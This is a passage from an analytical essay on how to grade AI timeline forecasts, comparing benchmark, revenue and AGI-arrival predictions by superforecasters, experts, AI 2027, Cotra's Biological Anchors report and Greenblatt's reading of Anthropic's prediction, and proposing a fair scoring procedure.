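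Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. Todd reports that the two companies passed $100 billion in July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the industry leaders by the end of the year may be too high.

An outdated starting figure also makes one LEAP result hard to interpret. Todd says that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, compared with an actual 5.7%, which seems to be another underestimate. But Murphy and colleagues say that the panelists saw a baseline of 2%, which the researchers who measured it later revised to about 4.1% for November 2024. If the 5.7% belongs to the revised series, the share grew by about 40%, so the panelists, who had expected it to double, overestimated the growth even though their forecast of the level was too low.

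Other forecasts correctly expected little change or expected too much. Todd and most other forecasters thought AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he says it hasn't. The AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Todd found that company leaders also expected slightly too much.

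The forecast of "no large effect on GDP" holds up only if it was about AI making workers more productive. Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that roughly half of US growth in the first half of 2025 came from the AI boom, largely through investment. Even then, the forecast doesn't show which camp judges better, because an outcome isn't evidence for either camp if both gave it the same probability. Todd, who thought AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, also wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while.

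### The same people's arrival dates

To show that one camp judges better, a grader needs forecasts of both nearer events and AI's arrival date from the same people. The AI Digest survey has both. Epoch AI compared the respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group gave higher benchmark forecasts, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

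Forecasts of nearer events are the most direct evidence available on which camp judges better, but there isn't much of it. The survey had ten questions with clear results, covering about a year. Hardly any respondents had long timelines, since 90% expected HLMI by 2040, so Epoch AI was mostly comparing people who said the late 2020s with people who said the 2030s.

The Persuasion Tournament has a wider spread of dates. Its forecasters estimated when an AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test against determined judges and meet three other standards, such as answering questions well across many fields. Hadshar, who wrote up these forecasts with the institute, gives a median of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. The experts also gave higher probabilities to the AI results. This fits the idea that people with shorter timelines judge AI better, but it is one comparison between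 two groups that differ in many other ways. Both groups also had long timelines in 2022, so neither represents the people who expected AGI within five years.

The institute also found no significant correlation between individual participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risk of human catastrophe by 2100. This is only indirect evidence about timelines, because a person can expect AGI soon and think it safe. The accuracy scores also came mostly from questions about other subjects, such as nuclear weapons and carbon capture.

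*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computers that might have experiences of their own, scored participants' skill by how well they guessed the answers of others in their field. The better guessers seemed more likely to expect rapid scaling, though the statistical evidence was weak. According to the paper, a good guesser may simply have known who else was taking part.

There is better evidence that forecasting skill doesn't automatically carry over to new subjects. Superforecasters were identified by their accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics. Their advantage on such questions lasted for years, according to research cited by Murphy and colleagues. But in 2022, superforecasters gave the benchmark scores that AI reached two or three years later less than half the probability that AI experts did. A good record on benchmark scores may likewise not carry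 over to forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

The order of the groups has also changed. In 2022, superforecasters expected slower progress on benchmarks than experts did. But in April and May 2026, the median superforecaster expected the 80% time horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, while the median expert expected 2030. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. Marking down today's superforecasters for their 2022 forecasts therefore partly penalizes them for views they no longer hold.

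LEAP could eventually run a much better test, because it repeatedly surveys the same people about both benchmarks and AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests this design may help identify which experts update most appropriately. The institute has said it wants to find its most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics.

### Several misses from one mistake

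Several underestimated benchmarks may not be separate pieces of evidence. In the Persuasion Tournament, the experts gave the four AI outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four were independent, multiplying these ratios would give about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts.

But the four outcomes were not independent, because better language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks and also won the Olympiad gold. If one trend explains all four, they are closer to a single observation, with a typical ratio of about 3 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere between 3 to 1 and 65 to 1, and probably nearer to 3 to 1.

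Todd's account of his own errors shows how this happens. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to its earlier rate, so he often forecast a point halfway between the two. The faster rate continued, and his forecasts were too low. He also misjudged the shape of the curve, treating a rise from 10% to 20% on a benchmark as much larger than a rise from 2% to 4%, though both are doublings. These two mistakes could cause misses on many benchmarks. He says he had corrected both by the end of 2025.

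A calibrated forecaster can easily have several misses in the same direction. Suppose the forecaster thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. Under fast progress, each of four benchmark scores has a 90% chance of beating their median forecast, and under slow progress each has a 10% chance. Each score then has an even chance overall, as it should for a median. The chance that all four beat the forecast is

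0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%

This forecaster would underestimate all four benchmarks one time in three, compared with about 6% of the time if the benchmarks were independent. Underestimating all four is therefore weaker evidence of poor judgment than it looks.

Successes call for the same caution, because someone who simply assumed that the fast trend would continue would have done well on nearly every benchmark question since 2024. They would deserve credit for one good judgement, rather than a separate one for each question.

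### Fast benchmarks and distant AGI

A forecaster who badly underestimated benchmark scores could still be right that AGI is far away, if benchmarks measure little of what AI still lacks. Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil. Erdil considers benchmark scores weaker evidence of progress towards HLMI than Lifland does, so his long timeline does not depend on the scores rising slowly. A FrontierMath score of 94% therefore surprises neither of them and hardly helps to decide between them.

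Suppose a reader gives equal credence to three views that imply different probabilities for the benchmark gains of the past few years. The reader can then calculate how much those gains should change their credence in each view.

| View | Credence before | Probability of rapid benchmark gains | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | 33% | 90% | 43% |
| AGI is distant because AI is improving slowly | 33% | 30% | 14% |
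| AGI is distant because benchmarks leave out most of what is missing | 33% | 90% | 43% |

The benchmark gains cut the reader's credence in the second view by more than half, but total credence in distant AGI only falls from 67% to 57%, because credence in the third view rises exactly as much as credence in the first.

Several writers have argued for something like the third view. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's best-known graph covers only software tasks and requires success only half the time. He adds that real software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside AI companies. He reports that the length of the real research tasks that AI completed at OpenAI, at 80% success, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's graph would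 predict. He attributes this to benchmark designers needing tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, when most real work is messier.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates two predictions that people often treat as one. He thinks the first, that AI will get much better very fast, has clearly come true. On the second, that AI will transform the world, he asks where the growth and the job losses are. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, he quotes a critic who replies that METR's time horizon, RE-Bench and similar measures have grown exponentially, and that extending those trends suggests very short timelines. Hanania and the critic can both be right about the record so far. They disagree about whether progress on those measures leads to AGI, and past benchmark scores can't settle that.

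Revenue is harder for sceptics to dismiss, because customers are paying for something. It beat even the forecasts of people who were unusually optimistic about AI. But a product can earn hundreds of billions of dollars without being close to doing every job, so revenue is a closer but still imperfect proxy for that milestone.

### How much the near record should count

People with short timelines have a decent case. Many of the forecasters who expected AGI to take decades also forecast low benchmark scores, rather than high scores that would prove unimportant. Some participants in the Persuasion Tournament argued for distant dates because they thought current methods had limits that more computing power could not overcome. Progress was faster than that argument implied, so the misses count against both the argument and the dates that depended on it.

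The FrontierMath forecasts also let us roughly compare panels. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest's respondents, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, forecast 40% for the end of 2025. In the second half of 2025, most of LEAP's panelists forecast less than Todd's 32% for the end of 2026. The AI Digest's respondents, who had shorter timelines, were far more accurate even though they forecast earlier and so had less information.

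But the respondents in the AI Digest survey chose to take part, while LEAP recruited its experts, so the two groups differ in more than their timelines. When Epoch AI compared people with short and longer timelines within one survey, those with short timelines no longer had an advantage. To forecast benchmarks well, people needed to expect the recent trend to continue, which someone with longer timelines, such as Erdil, could do as easily as Kokotajlo.

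The record therefore counts against particular reasons for expecting AGI late more than against late forecasts in general. If someone chose 2060 because they expected AI to improve slowly, a reader could reasonably cut the odds on that date by a factor of two or three. The odds should hardly change if the person chose it because they believe benchmarks miss most of what matters, at least until someone measures what the benchmarks miss.

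## Can a long-range model or scenario be graded by its intermediate steps?

A long-range forecast often contains shorter-range ones. A model of AI timelines needs inputs, such as the growth rate of computing power, and a scenario describes events leading up to its final outcome. Readers can check these inputs and events years before the forecast date, but it is harder to judge what their accuracy implies about that date.

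### AI 2027 and its pace multiplier

The AI 2027 scenario is easier to check than most because it contains many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. For each quantity, it estimates a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. If a quantity takes fifteen months to reach a level that it reaches after ten months in the scenario, its multiplier is 10/15, or about 0.67.

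| Quantity | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | OpenAI had one by October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Two curves | 1.04 times the pace of one curve, 0.66 times the pace of the other |

The time horizon has two multipliers because the group had shared a graph with an error. Progress was slightly ahead of a central run of the model behind the scenario but well behind the curve on the graph, so a critic and a defender could each quote a correct number.

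When Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the multipliers by category, such as revenue or computing power, they got an overall pace between 58% and 66%, which they summarized as roughly 65%. Giving every prediction equal weight produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they considered a worse indicator. For example, suppose a scenario makes six predictions about computing power, all on schedule (a multiplier of 1), and one prediction in each of two other categories, both with a multiplier of 0.4. The average over predictions is 0.85, but the average over categories is 0.6. Grouping by category prevents six versions of one trend from counting six times, but it also means that a single badly measured quantity can count as much as all six combined.

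A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on metrics and method. In the scenario, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence fills 2027. The table below shows the time since publication in April 2025 stretched by each multiplier.

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
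|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | The scenario as written | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 58% | Lowest aggregate, February | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | Headline figure, February | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Update, July | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median over individual predictions, February | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | Top of the range, August | March 2027 | April 2028 |

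The choice between the two February methods can therefore move the start of the takeoff by almost a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo also doubted the 65% dates because they expected growth in training compute and in the human workforce to slow. Their model, adjusted for this slowdown, put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo gave the 75% pace only a little weight, moving his Automated Coder forecast one month earlier because of it.

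### Why 65% is not a score

A pace multiplier compares reality with a single story, which was faster than either author's median forecast. If the scenario's AGI arrives in mid-2027, 27 months after publication, then Kokotajlo's median of 2028 implies a pace of about 69% (27/39) and Lifland's median of 2031 a pace of 36% (27/75). So a real pace of 65% is well behind the scenario, close to what Kokotajlo expected, and much faster than Lifland expected. (This is rough, since Lifland may have expected most of the delay to come after 2025.)

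The multiplier also doesn't reflect how confident a forecaster was. A forecaster who was certain the pace would be exactly 1 gets the same 0.65 as one who thought anything from 0.3 to 2 was plausible. A grader could use a proper scoring rule if the authors had published probabilities for the multiplier, such as an 80% chance that it would fall between 0.5 and 1.2.

Stretching the dates also assumes that the later chapters will run at the same pace as the early ones. But those chapters depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research, which the 2025 chapters hardly test. In 2025 the pseudonymous critic titotal made a related objection, that the model behind the scenario had very little empirical validation, and none for its assumption that the time horizon might grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

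A year or so of good results does little to show whether a long-range model has the right growth curve. Suppose that every doubling takes four months on one curve, while on another the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The first three doublings take 12 months on the first curve and 10.8 on the second, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. Ten doublings take 40 months on the first curve and 26 on the second, which goes to infinity at 40 months.

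Lifland conceded several of titotal's points and paid a $500 bounty for them. He agreed that the choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that nobody had published a better model. When another reader complained that the model had so many parameters the authors could tune to match their intuitions, Lifland replied that he had tried not to do this, but probably had done it to some extent.

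The same problem affects the grading, because Lifland and Kokotajlo marked their own work. AI companies don't publish the size of their largest training runs, and nobody has a good measure of how much AI speeds up their research, so the two compared their forecasts of both quantities with their own later estimates. Research speed-up came out behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the early-2025 speed-up.

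Qualitative predictions leave even more room for judgement. The scenario predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack or Teams. Its authors didn't think this had become especially common, but they judged the prediction correct in spirit because people were using agents more autonomously. That seems reasonable to me, but a hostile grader could mark the prediction wrong.

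In August the group dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, one of the slowest metrics. This looks convenient, though the group also dropped its late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on schedule. It also admitted clear misses. Public interest in AI showed no progress in the survey it had chosen, and the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as it does in the scenario. The group published a spreadsheet of its quantitative predictions and results, so outsiders can redo the February grading with different choices.

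### How Biological Anchors reached 2050

Cotra's 2020 report has fewer parts than AI 2027, and later data show more clearly which of them failed. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Start from the computation used to train the best AI of 2020. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations.
2. Estimate how much computation would be enough to train transformative AI. Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors. Some started from the human brain, and the largest, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP, counted all the computation in animal brains over the history of evolution. She weighted the anchors by plausibility.
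3. Estimate how fast effective compute grows, from companies' spending, the falling price of computation, and better algorithms that need less of it.
4. Find the date when the available computation reaches the requirement.

The result was a median of around 2050. A simplified version shows why the third step matters so much. If the requirement is twelve orders of magnitude above the 2020 level (a factor of a trillion), the wait is

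years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

At the 3.6-fold yearly growth assumed in Cotra's model, this takes 21.6 years, or until about 2042. At the 10.7-fold growth that later data suggest, it takes 11.7 years, or until about 2032. The simplified version leaves out all uncertainty, so its dates don't match Cotra's, but the ten-year gap between 2032 and 2042 comes entirely from the growth rate.

According to Alexander, Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were both close, so she more or less predicted the huge construction of data centres that followed. She left out the increasing length of training runs. Her big mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the later estimate is 3.0 times. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Correcting it alone would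 move the simplified date from 2042 to 2033.

Cotra based her 1.3 mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 program, had halved about every 16 months. That is a yearly factor of about 1.7. She chose a lower figure because researchers could optimize directly for a narrow test like this one, and she expected slower progress on a broader goal. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any of the other main ones. Later research found that algorithmic progress looks much slower on easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, than at the frontier.

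The corrected growth rates come from a 2025 report card by John Crox on Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox replaced Davidson's inputs with figures from Epoch AI and got 2030. Those figures combine data for 2020 to 2025 with projections of what companies will do over the next few years, so the 2030 date is another forecast and can't prove the old one wrong.

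Other parts of the report look wrong but hardly affected the date. One anchor assumed that AI would need to plan only seconds ahead, and another assumed years. AI systems have already passed the first without becoming transformative, and Alexander doubts that they will need the second. But the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's date. Even a tenfold error in the requirement moves the simplified model's date by less than two years.

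A reader of Alexander's essay suggested another explanation. Social pressure might already have fixed a respectable-sounding date, and Cotra might have adjusted something else to keep it if she had started with faster algorithmic progress. Alexander thought this unlikely because Cotra had used the only suitable study available at the time. The reader replied that when she shortened her median to 2040 in 2022, she gave about five reasons, none of them simply a higher figure for algorithmic progress. We can't know what she would have done. Correcting one input shows what the model would have produced, which may differ from what its author would have believed.

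### Is Cotra's median already wrong?

Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025) accused Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement of holding bad AI timelines, reaching them by invalid reasoning, and letting them control funding. Cotra's median, thirty years away when she published it, was a central example. Yudkowsky had written a long criticism of her report at the time, and he now called that criticism clearly correct.

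Whether Cotra's median was wrong is a separate question from whether it controlled funding, and one reply said that much of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had targeted scenarios with shorter timelines. On accuracy, some commenters on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* objected that Yudkowsky's own implied dates might do worse. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he tweeted that children conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which one commenter generously read as a median of late 2028. The same commenter guessed that Cotra's median for an AI that could kill everyone and run the economy alone would have been about 2056.

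The commenter argued that if such an AI arrives after 2037, Yudkowsky's implied forecast will have done worse than Cotra's explicit one. The exact year depends on how we measure errors. The quantile score for a median would switch to favoring Cotra's forecast at about 2042, halfway between 2029 and 2056. If we instead compare the two waits from 2020, 9 years and 36 years, both are wrong by a factor of two when the actual wait is 18 years, which puts the switch at 2038.

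Yudkowsky answered that he had never offered a forecast. By his account, he had said that nobody knew the date and that Cotra's premises were false, and, if pressed for the direction of her error, that her timelines were too long. He thought "I don't know" was better than a detailed wrong answer. I think this is a fair criticism of her method, because a critic can find a faulty step in an argument without having a better estimate. But "I don't know" can't be scored, so it can't support a claim to have forecast better.

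The defence also argued that Cotra deserves credit for resisting forecasts that were too short. Anthropic and AI 2027 had made prominent forecasts centred on or near 2027, while her report predicted a later date. That was useful if AI arrives in the 2040s, but not if it arrives in 2030, even though every forecast of 2027 would also have failed. Her credit depends on how much probability she gave to what actually happens, and other people's errors in the opposite direction can't add to it.

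Suppose Cotra and Yudkowsky had forecast the same event, and she gave it an 8% chance of happening by 2030 while he gave it 50%, the odds of his bet. If the event hasn't happened by 2030, the odds shift in her favour by 0.92/0.50, or about 1.8 to 1. If it has, they shift in his favour by 0.50/0.08, or about 6 to 1. The years so far have lowered her score very little, so neither side has won yet.

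Yudkowsky's side can show that Cotra's forecast was wrong only if transformative AI, as she defined it, arrives early. She defined it as software that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. An AI that many people call AGI might not meet that definition.

Critics don't need to wait to show that Cotra's reasoning was bad, but they have to rely on what she could have known in 2020. The later figure of 3.0 for algorithmic progress isn't enough. Stronger evidence comes from contemporary critics who identified the right weakness. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed that the algorithmic forecast rested on very little research. Marius Hobbhahn, with two more years of data, argued that algorithms would improve faster and that the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain inputs. Yudkowsky's criticism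 was less specific. He distrusted the anchors, which turned out not to matter much. He also expected a new AI paradigm to make the calculation obsolete, which Alexander says hasn't happened.

Cotra's defenders have to show that her report beat the alternatives available at the time. They have some evidence of this for one input, spending on training runs. The report predicted training runs costing $1 billion in 2025, while superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2050 to cost $300 million. Her spending forecast was much closer than theirs, even if her date turns out to be decades too late.

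### Working backwards from Anthropic's prediction

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 came with almost no intermediate steps. Amodei had said AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025, and perhaps essentially all of it by about March 2026. Greenblatt thought the first prediction had failed and that the share of code was a poor measure anyway. By late 2025, AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's employees committed, but those employees reported working only 20% to 40% faster.

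Greenblatt therefore worked out the steps himself in the Redwood Research post that gave the prediction a 6% chance. He assumed that powerful AI would finish training in March 2027 and that progress until then would be fairly smooth. He judged that the AI 2027 scenario reaches an equivalent system in September 2027, and that the real world in October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025. Anthropic's prediction thus needed 27 months of the scenario to happen in 17 months, about 1.6 times the scenario's pace. Measured progress in 2025 was about 0.65 times the scenario's pace.

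Greenblatt compressed the scenario to fit and took milestones from it. The milestones are based on how much AI speeds up research engineers, meaning how much faster they would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
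| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Usually completes two-week tasks, and nearly always completes those of a day or two |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Usually completes tasks of many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |

After that, AI would take over virtually all research engineering in December 2026 and virtually all AI research in February 2027. Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three or four times slower, so the end of 2026 would look like March in the table. In a reply under the forum copy of the Redwood Research post, he said that on this path the length of tasks AI could do would have to double in less than a month, while he expected each doubling to take about five and a half months.

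The March milestone came roughly on time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, reported a productivity boost of about 4x based on a survey of its staff. If that meant the same thing as Greenblatt's speed-up, the June milestone came two months early. But Greenblatt thought this very unlikely in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic had said little about the survey's questions, and his own low-confidence guess was about 1.75x for research engineering.

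Other statements by Anthropic support the lower figure. The company estimated that AI would have to boost productivity roughly ten times more than it did at the time to double the speed of overall AI progress. By Greenblatt's calculation, a true speed-up of only about 5x would be enough to double it, so the 4x figure probably measures something else. *Over eight months of progress in two* also quotes Anthropic attributing the model's identifiable gains to human research, without significant help from AI. On Greenblatt's path, the later milestones depend on AI's help with research.

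The June and September milestones look like misses, though the evidence is indirect. The Mythos preview has an 80% time horizon of about three hours, far short of nearly always completing tasks that take a day or two. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a coding speed-up of about 2x at AI companies and cited Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour in general. Both are far below the 5x the path required for September. If the 4x from Anthropic's survey was right after all, the gap is much smaller.

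Greenblatt was also wrong, in the other direction. He expected a 1.75x speed-up at the end of 2026, and he guesses it came in April. The trend he extrapolated had METR's 80% time horizon reaching three hours at the end of the year, but it reached three hours in May. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

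He had planned for this case in November 2025, when he wrote that if progress fell between his forecast and the path he had drawn for Anthropic, he would move to shorter timelines and Anthropic should probably move to longer ones. When a result falls between two forecasts, both forecasters should move toward it, and saying so beforehand makes it harder for either to claim the result as a victory.

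One later milestone came surprisingly close to happening early. On Greenblatt's path, AI could usually complete enormous software projects from scratch by October or November 2026 if the results were easy to check. His example was rewriting the compiler for the programming language Rust. By spring 2026, Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely on its own, and Greenblatt's AI agents had done what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work on large projects. Such projects suit AI because it can write tests and keep correcting its work until they pass. Most AI research is harder to check or needs better judgement, so this success was a smaller step toward full automation than it would have seemed in 2025.

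Greenblatt also said that if AI met the June milestone, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%, which multiplies the odds by less than three. He would still think the forecast would probably fail, even though it was on schedule nine months before its date.

Missing the milestones counts against Anthropic's prediction, but less than it would if Anthropic had chosen them. The company could reply that it had expected slow progress followed by a sudden breakthrough, or that its prediction was less firm than Greenblatt assumed. In its submission to the US government, it said only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The final test still comes at Greenblatt's cut-off of July 2027.

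### Stating which step matters

A forecast's parts can be right while its date is wrong, as appears to have happened to Cotra. The reverse would happen if AGI arrived around 2030 through larger versions of today's methods. Yudkowsky would then have been right that 2050 was too late, even though the new paradigm he expected never came. Alexander gives him partial credit for this, because Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come early if either existing methods worked quickly or researchers found something better.

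A forecaster can make such cases easier to judge by saying in advance how far each input would move the date. Cotra partly did this by discussing which inputs mattered most and giving readers a tool for changing them. Using the simplified model above, she could have written that faster algorithmic progress, at 3.0 times a year, would bring the date forward by about nine years, while a tenfold error in the computation required would move it by less than two. Critics would then have known to focus on algorithmic progress rather than on details of the computation estimate, such as how to count prehistoric animals' brains.

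How much AI speeds up AI research is the most important step to grade in AI 2027, since the scenario's 2027 takeoff depends on it. It is also one of the hardest. The estimates of AI's effect on programmers' productivity that Kokotajlo considered in August ranged from 1.04x, in a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, to 4x, in Anthropic's survey. OpenAI's revenue is much easier to measure and was slightly ahead of schedule, but it could stay on schedule for years without any takeoff.

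## What would a fair comparison of short, medium and long timelines require?

Existing forecasts differ too much to show which camp forecasts best, so a fair comparison would need new forecasts, collected before anyone knows the results. Each step below prevents a particular mistake.

### A procedure

1. Give everyone the same milestone, in the same words. Otherwise a forecaster can win by picking an easier one. In the AI Impacts surveys, asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the 50% date by more than fifty years.

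2. Collect all the forecasts in the same week. Someone who forecasts a year later knows that nothing arrived in the meantime and has seen another year of progress. Newcomers can join a new round each year, scored separately.

3. Ask for whole distributions. Each person could give the probability of arrival by the end of 2028, 2030, 2035, 2045, 2060 and 2100, and the probability of "never". Medians alone would leave everyone tied until the first one passed. "Never" needs its own line, because without it a sceptic would have to put probability on years in which they don't expect AGI at all.

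4. Publish the list of participants at the start and score everyone on it. If twenty people each name a different year between 2027 and 2046, one of them may well be right, and will look brilliant if everyone has forgotten the other nineteen. A person who stops answering keeps their last forecast.

5. Choose the scoring rule and the evaluation dates in advance, for example the log score at the end of 2028, 2031 and 2036. A grader who chooses them afterwards can often choose the winner.

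6. Include a baseline that needs no expertise, such as a 5% chance of arrival every year. A camp that beats its rivals but loses to the baseline hasn't shown much skill. This happens to good forecasters. On the AI questions that had resolved by March 2023, Metaculus's crowd had an average Brier score of 0.237, while giving every question 36.5%, about the share that resolved yes, would have scored 0.232. (Nobody knew that share in advance, so this baseline had some help.)

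7. Sort people into camps by the medians they registered, and publish each person's score as well as the camp's. Averaging forecasts flatters a camp. Suppose one member gives a 40% chance to the year in which AGI arrives and another gives 4%. Their log penalties are 1.3 and 4.6 bits, an average of 3.0, but their averaged forecast of 22% has a penalty of only 2.2. Comparing a whole camp's average with one person from another camp would therefore be unfair to that person.

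LEAP already meets the first two conditions. The other steps need little more than organisation. The much harder problems are deciding when AGI has arrived and how to score forecasts if people deliberately delay it.

### Has AGI already arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI hype, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say this, according to Fortune (2026). Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his objection that Huang had offered "no evidence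 and no definitions".

OpenAI's claim relied heavily on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. Astra scored 62.7% when ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran it with standard software that lets a model keep its own notes, and 99.9% with software that uses memory features OpenAI had designed. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the company based its declaration of the AGI era on the 99.9% score.

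ARC Prize was more modest, calling the result a major milestone in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* but writing, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games have fixed rules and goals that don't capture the open-endedness of the real world. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software, which Astra did not fully do. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because the "G" stands for "general".

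The disagreement is more about the meaning of "AGI" than about the model. Marcus called Astra pretty impressive in a post that gleem quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. Huang had already announced AGI in March. A podcaster asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion, and Fortune (2026) reports that he answered, "I think we've achieved AGI." He added that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable. Few AI researchers accept that definition, so a grader should use his March date only if the forecasters were predicting when AI could build a billion-dollar company.

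An essay in Nature in February 2026 gives an even earlier date, arguing that AI already counted as AGI by then. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus and two colleagues replied that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. But critics can shift their definitions too. Forrester, which accepts that AGI has arrived, complains that Marcus helped to develop one definition and then argued from ten requirements in a bet he had made. Forrester thinks several of those requirements are closer to superintelligence.

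The organisers should fix the wording before they collect forecasts and appoint judges who aren't selling a product or betting on the outcome. The judges should wait a few months after a launch before ruling, because the published figures may change. According to the Next Web, OpenAI revised five of its published figures after Astra came out.

A stricter milestone would help. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil forecast when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people do remotely, and a puzzle score has little bearing on whether it can. But whether AI has reached that milestone may depend on the last few jobs, which employers might keep for humans for legal reasons.

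If the judges still disagree, they can score the forecasts under each defensible date. Asha, Ben and Carla, the invented forecasters of 2021, gave probabilities of 40%, 15% and 3% to arrival by the end of 2026. If each spread that probability evenly over the six years, they gave 6.7%, 2.5% and 0.5% to arrival in 2026 alone. The table shows their penalties at the end of 2026.

| When AGI arrived | Log score, in bits (Asha / Ben / Carla) | Ranked probability score, in years (Asha / Ben / Carla) |
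|---|---|---|
| Mid-February 2026 | 3.9 / 5.3 / 7.6 | 0.55 / 0.68 / 0.83 |
| 3 September 2026 | 3.9 / 5.3 / 7.6 | 0.39 / 0.28 / 0.31 |
| Not yet | 0.74 / 0.23 / 0.04 | 0.32 / 0.045 / 0.002 |

On the log score, Asha wins if AGI arrived at any time in 2026 and comes last if it hasn't arrived. On the ranked probability score, Asha wins if AGI arrived in February, but Ben wins if it arrived in September, because Asha's higher probabilities have then counted in her favour for only four months. A grader who finds results like these should report that the ranking depends on the disputed question of whether and when AGI arrived, and shouldn't name a winner.

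A reader who is unsure whether AGI has arrived can still compare the forecasts by averaging the credences they would have in each case, weighted by how likely they think each case is. Suppose they began with equal credence in the three forecasts and now think there is a 10% chance that AGI arrived in 2026. Their credences are then 29% for Asha, 34% for Ben and 37% for Carla, so Carla still leads. Asha catches up with the other two only if the reader gives a 19% chance to AGI having arrived. That was the reader's original probability of arrival by now, the average of the forecasters' 40%, 15% and 3%, so a higher probability would raise their credence in Asha's forecast above where it began.

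### When people choose to slow down

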